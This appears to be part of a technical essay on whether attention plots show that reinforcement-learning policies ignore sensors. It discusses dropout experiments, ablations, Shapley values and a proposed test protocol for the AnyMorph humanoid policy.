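*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov et al., 2026) separates the question of which sensors matter to a policy from the question of how well the policy copes without some of them. The *AnyMorph* argument conflates the two. The researchers trained policies to control the shape of the hot plasma in DIII-D, a fusion reactor in San Diego. The policies are ordinary neural networks without attention, and they receive signals from 114 magnetic sensors, some of which are usually out of order.

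Sorokin and colleagues trained four policies, giving each magnetic sensor a 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being missing for a whole episode. They replaced a missing signal with its average value. They ranked the inputs by the gradient of the network's estimate of the plasma shape error.

The four rankings were almost the same, with correlations above 0.96 over all 146 inputs and between 0.77 and 0.90 within the 60 most important. For the two policies with the most dropout, keeping the highest-ranked sensors always gave better control than keeping the same number at random. For the 30% policy, the ranking helped substantially once at least 58 sensors remained, reducing the average shape error from 8.1 to 5.7 centimetres.

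The 10% policy also did better with its highest-ranked sensors than with random ones in most cases, but it still couldn't control the plasma well with few sensors. During training, it had about 103 working sensors on average and rarely fewer than 80. Mostly the same sensors were important to all four policies, but the policies differed greatly in how many sensors they could lose. Knowing which inputs a policy relies on least was not enough to predict whether it could run without them.

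The evidence for dropout is less clear when fewer sensors fail. With the 33 sensors that were broken at DIII-D, the 10% policy had an average error of 5.4 centimetres and the 30% policy 4.1. But in a separate comparison, Sorokin and colleagues report an error of 4.0 centimetres on the same broken sensors for a policy trained without dropout. They trained each version only once, so part of the difference between the 10% and 30% policies may be chance. The magnetic sensors also overlap a good deal, and this may be enough to make up for the loss of 33.

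### Driving programs that depend on two sensors

A policy can also be robust to faults in the sensors it depends on most. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a trained neural policy to guide a search for short, readable programs that could drive a simulated racing car. One program for the accelerator uses only two of the car's 29 sensors, those for engine speed and position across the track. The other 27 don't appear in the code, so it is clear without an attention plot that the program ignores them.

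Verma and colleagues then made these two sensors fail at random, so that a blocked sensor returned no reading. They chose them because they knew that the programs depended on them. The neural policy also received both, along with the other 27. The table gives the distance each car covered before it crashed:

| Track and chance of blocking | Neural policy | Program |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1, 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
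| CG-Speedway-1, 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg, 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg, 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

The test put the programs at a disadvantage, but they still drove about 12 to 94 times as far as the neural policy. The neural policy had more information available, but evidently hadn't learned to fall back on it when sensors broke.

The form of the program may explain part of this robustness. It uses the position sensor only to choose between two nearly identical rules, which aim for engine speeds of 0.44 and 0.40 on the simulator's scale. Choosing the wrong rule changes the accelerator command by only about 0.16. The programs also steer much more smoothly than the neural policy, so a bad reading may destabilize the car less. Both explanations are plausible, but Verma and colleagues did not test them separately.

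### What dark cells and robustness imply about each other

If every dark cell in the *AnyMorph* plot belonged to an ignored sensor, the policy would be safe only from faults in those sensors. If it relied on 20 of its 162 sensors, had no substitute for any of them, and each sensor had an independent 10% chance of failing, it would avoid a harmful fault only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). A policy that needed all 162 would do far worse. But a policy that used many sensors and could replace any of them from the others could do better than either, and its attention plot might be bright or dark.

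Dark cells therefore support a prediction about particular sensors, not about robustness in general, and only if the low weights reflect low dependence on those sensors during the fault. The cases above are another reason for caution, because several policies became robust without learning to ignore anything, and copying one aspect of a robust policy's attention reproduced little of its robustness.

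The reverse inference, from robustness to the conclusion that the policy ignores sensors with dark cells, is no stronger. Suppose four possibilities seem equally likely for such a sensor: the policy ignores it, can replace it, has learned to cope without it, or needs it. Suppose also that the policy would certainly survive a fault in the first case, would have an 80% chance of surviving in the second and third, and would fail in the fourth. If the policy survives, the probability that it ignores the sensor rises only from 25% to 38%. The test mainly shows that the policy can manage without the sensor.

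Trabucco and colleagues trained the *AnyMorph* policy without sensor noise or dropout, but two other parts of its training may have helped prepare it for sensor faults. The policy learned to control several bodies, some of which lacked limbs and therefore all the sensors on those limbs. It also trained with random noise added to its actions, which gave it practice in recovering from wrong movements like those a faulty sensor can cause. Neither condition is the same as a broken sensor on an intact body.

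Redundancy is also a plausible explanation, because the positions and velocities of connected limbs carry much of the same information. The policy kept about half of its return when noise replaced half of its sensors. That partial loss is at least as consistent with a policy that uses many overlapping readings as with one that ignores most of them. Ignoring sensors may still explain some of the robustness, particularly for readings that never change, but the robustness is not evidence that it does.

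## How to test whether a policy ignores a sensor

An attention plot and a robustness curve both leave open what a policy does with a particular sensor. Changing that sensor's reading and measuring what follows comes much closer to an answer. Each meaning of "ignoring" needs its own version of the experiment:

| Claim | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The reading does not affect the action | One reading at a recorded step | Change in the torques at that step |
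| The policy does not need the sensor | The reading at every step of an episode | Change in the return |
| A fault in the sensor does no harm | The same, with noisy, blank, frozen and offset readings | Change in the return and in the number of falls |

### Changing one reading at a recorded step

An experimenter records all the sensor readings at every step of some normal episodes. They then replace one sensor's reading at one recorded step and run the network with the original reading and with the new one. The difference between the two sets of torques is the effect of the replacement. Unlike an attention weight, it includes effects through every route in the network, such as other tokens and earlier layers.

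This test takes little compute because it doesn't need the simulator. It is also exact for the *AnyMorph* policy, which always computes the same torques from the same readings when its training noise is turned off. A sensor that matters only during a stumble may barely change the average over all steps, so the experimenter should also report the largest change in each motor's torque.

Softmax weights are never zero, so almost every sensor will have some effect, and the experimenter needs a limit below which a change in the action counts as negligible. A limit of 0.01 is small compared with the random noise that Trabucco and colleagues added to actions during training, which had a standard deviation of 0.126 on a range from −1 to 1. But random errors partly cancel over time, whereas a constant error can push the robot steadily to one side. Adding a constant 0.01 to each torque of an intact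 robot would show whether the limit is low enough.

### Choosing the replacement value

The result can depend on the value that replaces the reading, and each common choice has a weakness:

| Replacement | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Zero | Can be far outside the normal range, so the test measures the reaction to a fault |
| The sensor's mean | Can be a value that the sensor never produces, and leaves rare, extreme readings untested |
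| A value from another episode | Can contradict the other readings |
| A value predicted from the other readings | Can hide the use of a sensor that duplicates others |

A foot-contact sensor that reads 1 on the ground and 0 in the air might have a mean of 0.5, which matches neither state. A knee angle from another episode is realistic by itself but may be impossible with the current position of the shin.

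Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid impossible combinations by averaging the policy's behaviour over states that match the remaining readings. This measures the information a reading provides, not whether the network uses it. Their example is a function that returns its first input and never uses its second. If the two inputs are related, the second helps to predict the output, so this method can give it some of the credit. Replacing the second input independently of the first gives it no credit, which is correct.

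A replacement reading that contradicts another sensor can help show whether a policy uses the sensor being tested. The earlier policy averages two height sensors, which both read 1.4 metres. Replacing one reading with a value predicted from the other gives 1.4 again, so the average stays the same. Replacing it with a reading of 1.2 from another episode lowers the average to 1.3, which shows that the policy uses the sensor. Values from other episodes are therefore the best first choice for testing whether a reading affects the action.

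The choice of baseline also matters for existing rankings of sensors. Yu and colleagues measured how much each reading of their four-legged robot influenced its actions, relative to a baseline of zero. Four of the nine types of reading accounted for about 80% of the total influence: joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the linear and angular velocities of the body. Zero is an ordinary value for a velocity, but the direction of gravity is never zero in all its components, so part of its high score may come from the baseline. They also successfully trained policies on these four types alone, which supports the ranking without relying on a baseline, but a policy trained on all nine may still use the other five.

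### Replacing an input while the robot acts

To find out whether a policy needs a sensor, an experimenter has to replace the sensor's readings while the policy is controlling the robot. Kim and Park (2026) did this in *IMPACT-VLA* with OpenVLA-OFT, the robot-arm model that often ignored its instructions in the tests by Fei and colleagues. The model has four inputs: a scene camera, a wrist camera, proprioception and a written instruction.

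For each of 30 simulated tasks, Kim and Park recorded one successful run and divided it into three to six phases at points where the robot's movement changed. They then replaced certain inputs during chosen phases and let the robot continue to the end. In the main experiment, the replacements were an average image, an average set of joint readings or an empty instruction. The other inputs still reflected where the arm had ended up, so an early error could grow or disappear as it would in real use.

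The most important input changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In one group of tasks, the instruction contributed most near the start, and the wrist camera and proprioception became more important later. Someone who removed the instruction only in the last phase could wrongly conclude that the model ignores it. A test on a walking robot should likewise cover the whole episode, including the first steps and any stumbles.

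Kim and Park also checked whether a cheaper test could find the inputs that matter. They ranked all the combinations of input and phase in several ways, removed the top one to five from each ranking, and measured how much success fell. A higher score means that the ranking found more important combinations:

| Basis of the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Average contribution to success, with many sets of other inputs available | 0.810 |
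| Loss of success after replacing one combination | 0.780 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 |
| Random order | 0.278 |

As a test, the immediate change in the action was much better than chance but worse than measuring success. Testing recorded steps is therefore a useful first screen, but it doesn't replace running episodes. The evidence comes from one model, and the phases came from a single successful run of each task.

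When Kim and Park replaced the inputs with grey images, blurred images or noise instead of averages, the importance rankings stayed similar, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. The effect sizes depended on the replacement, so Kim and Park rely mainly on the rankings. A claim that a policy ignores a sensor is about the size of an effect, so rankings alone aren't enough to support it. The claim should hold with several replacement values before anyone accepts it.

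### Faults and changes in the environment

In the fault test, scaling the noise and offsets to each sensor's normal variation would make the results comparable across sensors. Trabucco and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 1 for every reading, which is extreme for an angle that varies by 0.2 radians but mild for a velocity that varies by 5 radians per second. The test should also freeze each sensor at several points, since a reading from mid-stride may mislead the policy more than one from a standing start.

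A sensor can also seem unnecessary because the test environment never changes. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated human arm that has to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a display. Their "attention" is a saliency measure that traces the network's output back to its inputs, not a set of softmax weights. The policies relied more on proprioception than on vision. This works while the buttons stay in place, because the policy can move the arm to a familiar position without using vision to locate the button.

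Beylier and colleagues then trained new policies with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres at random. These policies paid significantly more attention to the buttons, which supports the view that the original policies had learned to rely too heavily on a redundant input. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing separately trained policies, and those trained with moving buttons also performed much worse, scoring an average of −4.5 instead of 76.4. Moving the buttons for a policy trained with fixed ones would directly test whether it ignores them.

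### Two sensors that duplicate each other

Removing sensors one at a time fails when they can replace each other. Suppose a robot has two height sensors, A and B, and needs at least one of them to walk:

| Available height sensors | Return |
|---|---|
| A and B | 5,000 |
| A only | 5,000 |
| B only | 5,000 |
| Neither | 500 |

Removing either sensor A or sensor B alone changes nothing, but the robot falls if it loses both. An experimenter who only removed one sensor at a time would wrongly conclude that the robot needs neither.

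The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, takes such combinations into account. It adds the sensors one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when it joins:

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(earlier sensors and i) − v(earlier sensors)]

φ_i is the Shapley value of sensor i, and v is the return when the policy has only the listed sensors. If A is added first, it raises the return from 500 to 5,000, and B then adds nothing. If B is added first, the contributions are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each sensor a Shapley value of (4,500 + 0) / 2 = 2,250, and the two values add up to the 4,500 gain from having both sensors.

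The same calculation works for actions if v measures the action instead of the return. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the two versions separately. Beechey and colleagues warn that the action version alone can be wrong or incomplete about which readings matter, as in their road sign example. An experimenter can also choose when to withhold the readings. *BXRL* (2026) describes one version that restricts the policy at every state and another that restricts it at a single state. The first fits a claim about a whole walk, while the second could show how much the foot sensor matters at the moment of a stumble.

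A low Shapley value doesn't prove that a policy ignores a sensor. If the robot had ten interchangeable height sensors, they would split a total value of 4,500 equally, so each would have only 450. Contributions can also cancel. A sensor that raises the return by 300 when it's added early and lowers it by 300 when it's added late could have a value of zero. A policy ignores a sensor only if the sensor's contribution is zero whichever other sensors are available.

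Checking every combination of the humanoid's 162 sensors would take about 6 × 10^48 tests. Kim and Park estimated their Shapley values from 128 random orders. Using 128 orders for the humanoid would take 20,864 episodes, which is feasible in a simulator. In artificial problems small enough to calculate exactly, their estimated rankings correlated with the true ones at above 0.89, but 162 sensors might need more orders.

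Kim and Park also found signs of overlap between inputs at different stages of a task. They examined 1,046 pairs in which an early input and a later one seemed to substitute for each other. On average, the later input added 0.025 to the success rate when the early one was intact and 0.082 when they had replaced the early one. They had selected the pairs for showing this pattern, which exaggerates the increase, but 38 of the pairs still showed it on average in fresh runs. The robot often finished such tasks without returning to its original path, so its actions could stay different even when the outcome was the same.

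The most practical way to test a claim about many sensors is to replace all the supposedly ignored ones together. In the example, that would show that the robot needs a height sensor.

### Deletion orders and masks of equal size

The *AnyMorph* experiment, which broke the least-attended sensors first, still needs its two missing comparisons: a random order and the most-attended sensors first. Take the earlier example of a policy that uses 40 of its 162 sensors, and suppose that those 40 have the most attention. After 81 faults, the three orders would have these effects:

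| Order of faults | Useful sensors broken |
|---|---|
| Least-attended first | 0 |
| Random | About 20 |
| Most-attended first | 40 |

If attention were unrelated to usefulness, the experimenter would break about 20 useful sensors under each order, and the three curves would look much the same. A single random order can give an unrepresentative result by chance, so the experimenter should average over perhaps 20 random orders. The experimenter could also rank the sensors by their measured effect on the action, as a benchmark for how far attention falls short of a direct test.

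A similar control works for parts of an image. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *See like a Robot*, gave the robot model π0.5 an extra input called a pointmap, which stores the three-dimensional position of whatever appears at each pixel, measured from the robot's gripper. To test whether the model used the positions of the target object and the robot, they masked those parts of the pointmap and left the ordinary camera image unchanged. They also tried two masks of the same size elsewhere. The success rates on eight tasks that involved picking up and placing objects were:

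| Masked part of the pointmap | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 52.9% |
| Target object and robot | 42.1% |
| Same shape, moved to an irrelevant place | 51.5% |
| Same number of scattered pixels | 52.5% |

Masking itself evidently did little damage, so most of the 10.8-point loss came from losing the positions of the object and the robot. The design also partly answers the objection to fixed placeholders. Lee and colleagues used a learned mask value for missing depth measurements during training, so the model had already been trained on some masked pixels. The result is weaker evidence that the model ignores the background, because they give no margins of error for the masked runs and the 1.4-point loss from the moved mask could be a small real effect or chance.

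Beylier and colleagues used a comparable control in Breakout. Policies from two learning algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, while policies from A2C and PPO had about 20%. When the bricks changed colour, the DQN and QR-DQN policies failed almost completely, but the A2C and PPO policies performed about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall harmed none of the policies. The saliency measure correctly predicted which policies were vulnerable, but the share alone can't be used to predict how much harm a change will do, because policies with 20% of their saliency on the bricks showed no clear loss.

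### Repeating the test with random weights

Some patterns come from a network's architecture and would appear without any training. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, checked for this in networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one customer at a time. For each choice, Afifi used gradients to find the most influential customer, altered that customer's data and recorded whether the network chose differently. Afifi then did the same with copies of the networks that had random weights:

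| Type of network | Choice changed, trained | Choice changed, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47% | 27% |
| Graph-based | 49% | 12% |
| Graph-based with specialised sub-networks | 47% | 14% |

Afifi concludes that the architecture produces part of the apparent influence in the attention network, but the 27% figure may overstate how much. The alterations reduced the log-probability of the original choice by an average of 6.18 in the trained attention networks but only 0.01 in the random ones. The random networks probably rated their top options almost equally, so almost any alteration could change the choice. An experimenter should therefore record how much the output changes as well as whether the decision changes.

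A copy of the *AnyMorph* policy with random weights would make a good control for its attention plot. The copy would have to process readings recorded from the trained policy, because a humanoid it controlled would soon fall. If the random network gave all 162 sensors similar scores, the whole plot would be dark. Training would then explain the bright cells in the original plot, but dark cells alone would not show that the policy had learned to ignore those sensors.

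### How small an effect counts as none

An experiment with too few episodes can miss a real effect. Suppose the humanoid's average return is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000 between episodes. With ten normal episodes and ten in which the experimenter replaces a sensor's readings, the 95% margin of error on the difference in average return is about ±940. The experiment would usually miss a real loss of 10%, or 500 points.

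To rule out an important effect, the experimenter has to decide in advance how large a loss would matter. If the limit is 5% of the return, or 250 points, the whole confidence interval for the loss must lie below 250. With 500 episodes in each condition, the margin of error is about ±124, so an observed loss of 100 would pass the test and one of 200 would not. For each share of broken sensors, Trabucco and colleagues ran one episode per body in each of four training runs, which is enough to reveal a collapse but probably not to rule out a modest loss.

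The limit should apply to the whole group of supposedly ignored sensors. If 100 sensors each reduced the return by 0.5%, each one would pass a 5% limit, but together they could halve the return.

### A protocol for the AnyMorph policy

The following experiment would test the claim that the humanoid's policy ignores most of its sensors:

1. Train the policy in four separate runs with the published code. Each run takes about seven days on one graphics card.
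2. Record 100 episodes per run with the full humanoid, including some in which it gets pushed. List the sensors whose weight in the last decoder layer stays below 0.01 for every motor and in both heads. These are the dark sensors. Count the 45 constant readings separately, since ignoring them is no achievement.
3. Fix the limits before testing, for example 0.01 for any torque and 5% for the return.
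4. At the recorded steps, replace each dark sensor's reading with values from other episodes. Then replace all the dark sensors together, using readings from a single moment so that they agree with one another.
5. Run 500 episodes with working sensors and 500 in which all the dark sensors play back another episode. Repeat with mean values and with noisy, blank, frozen and offset readings.
6. Repeat the fifth step with 20 random sets of sensors of the same size, and with the same number of most-attended sensors.
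7. Plot the attention weights of a copy with random weights, using the same recorded readings.

The possible results have different implications:

| Result | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| Torques and return stay within the limits in every test, and random sets cause much larger losses | Confirms that the policy ignores the dark sensors and is safe from the tested faults in them |
| Torques change, but the return does not | Refutes the claim that the policy ignores them, although it can do without them |
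| No dark sensor matters alone, but the return falls when all of them change | Refutes it, because the policy needs the sensors as a group |
| Values from other episodes do no harm, but faults do | Refutes the claim that ignoring these sensors protects the policy when they break |
| Random sets do no more harm than the dark set | Shows that low attention does not identify the sensors the policy can lose |

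If all four runs confirmed the result, it would support a claim about the design, but if they disagreed, the claim would apply only to particular trained networks. Disagreement is possible because Afifi found that separately trained copies of the same routing network agreed on the most influential customer only about half the time.

To explain why *AnyMorph* coped better than earlier methods, the experimenter should also break the same sensors in *AnyMorph* and Amorpheus, first only dark sensors and then only bright ones, and compare the share of its normal return that each policy keeps. If ignoring the dark sensors explains the advantage, *AnyMorph* should be well ahead when dark sensors fail and lose most of that lead when bright ones do. If its lead is just as large when bright sensors fail, its robustness has another cause.
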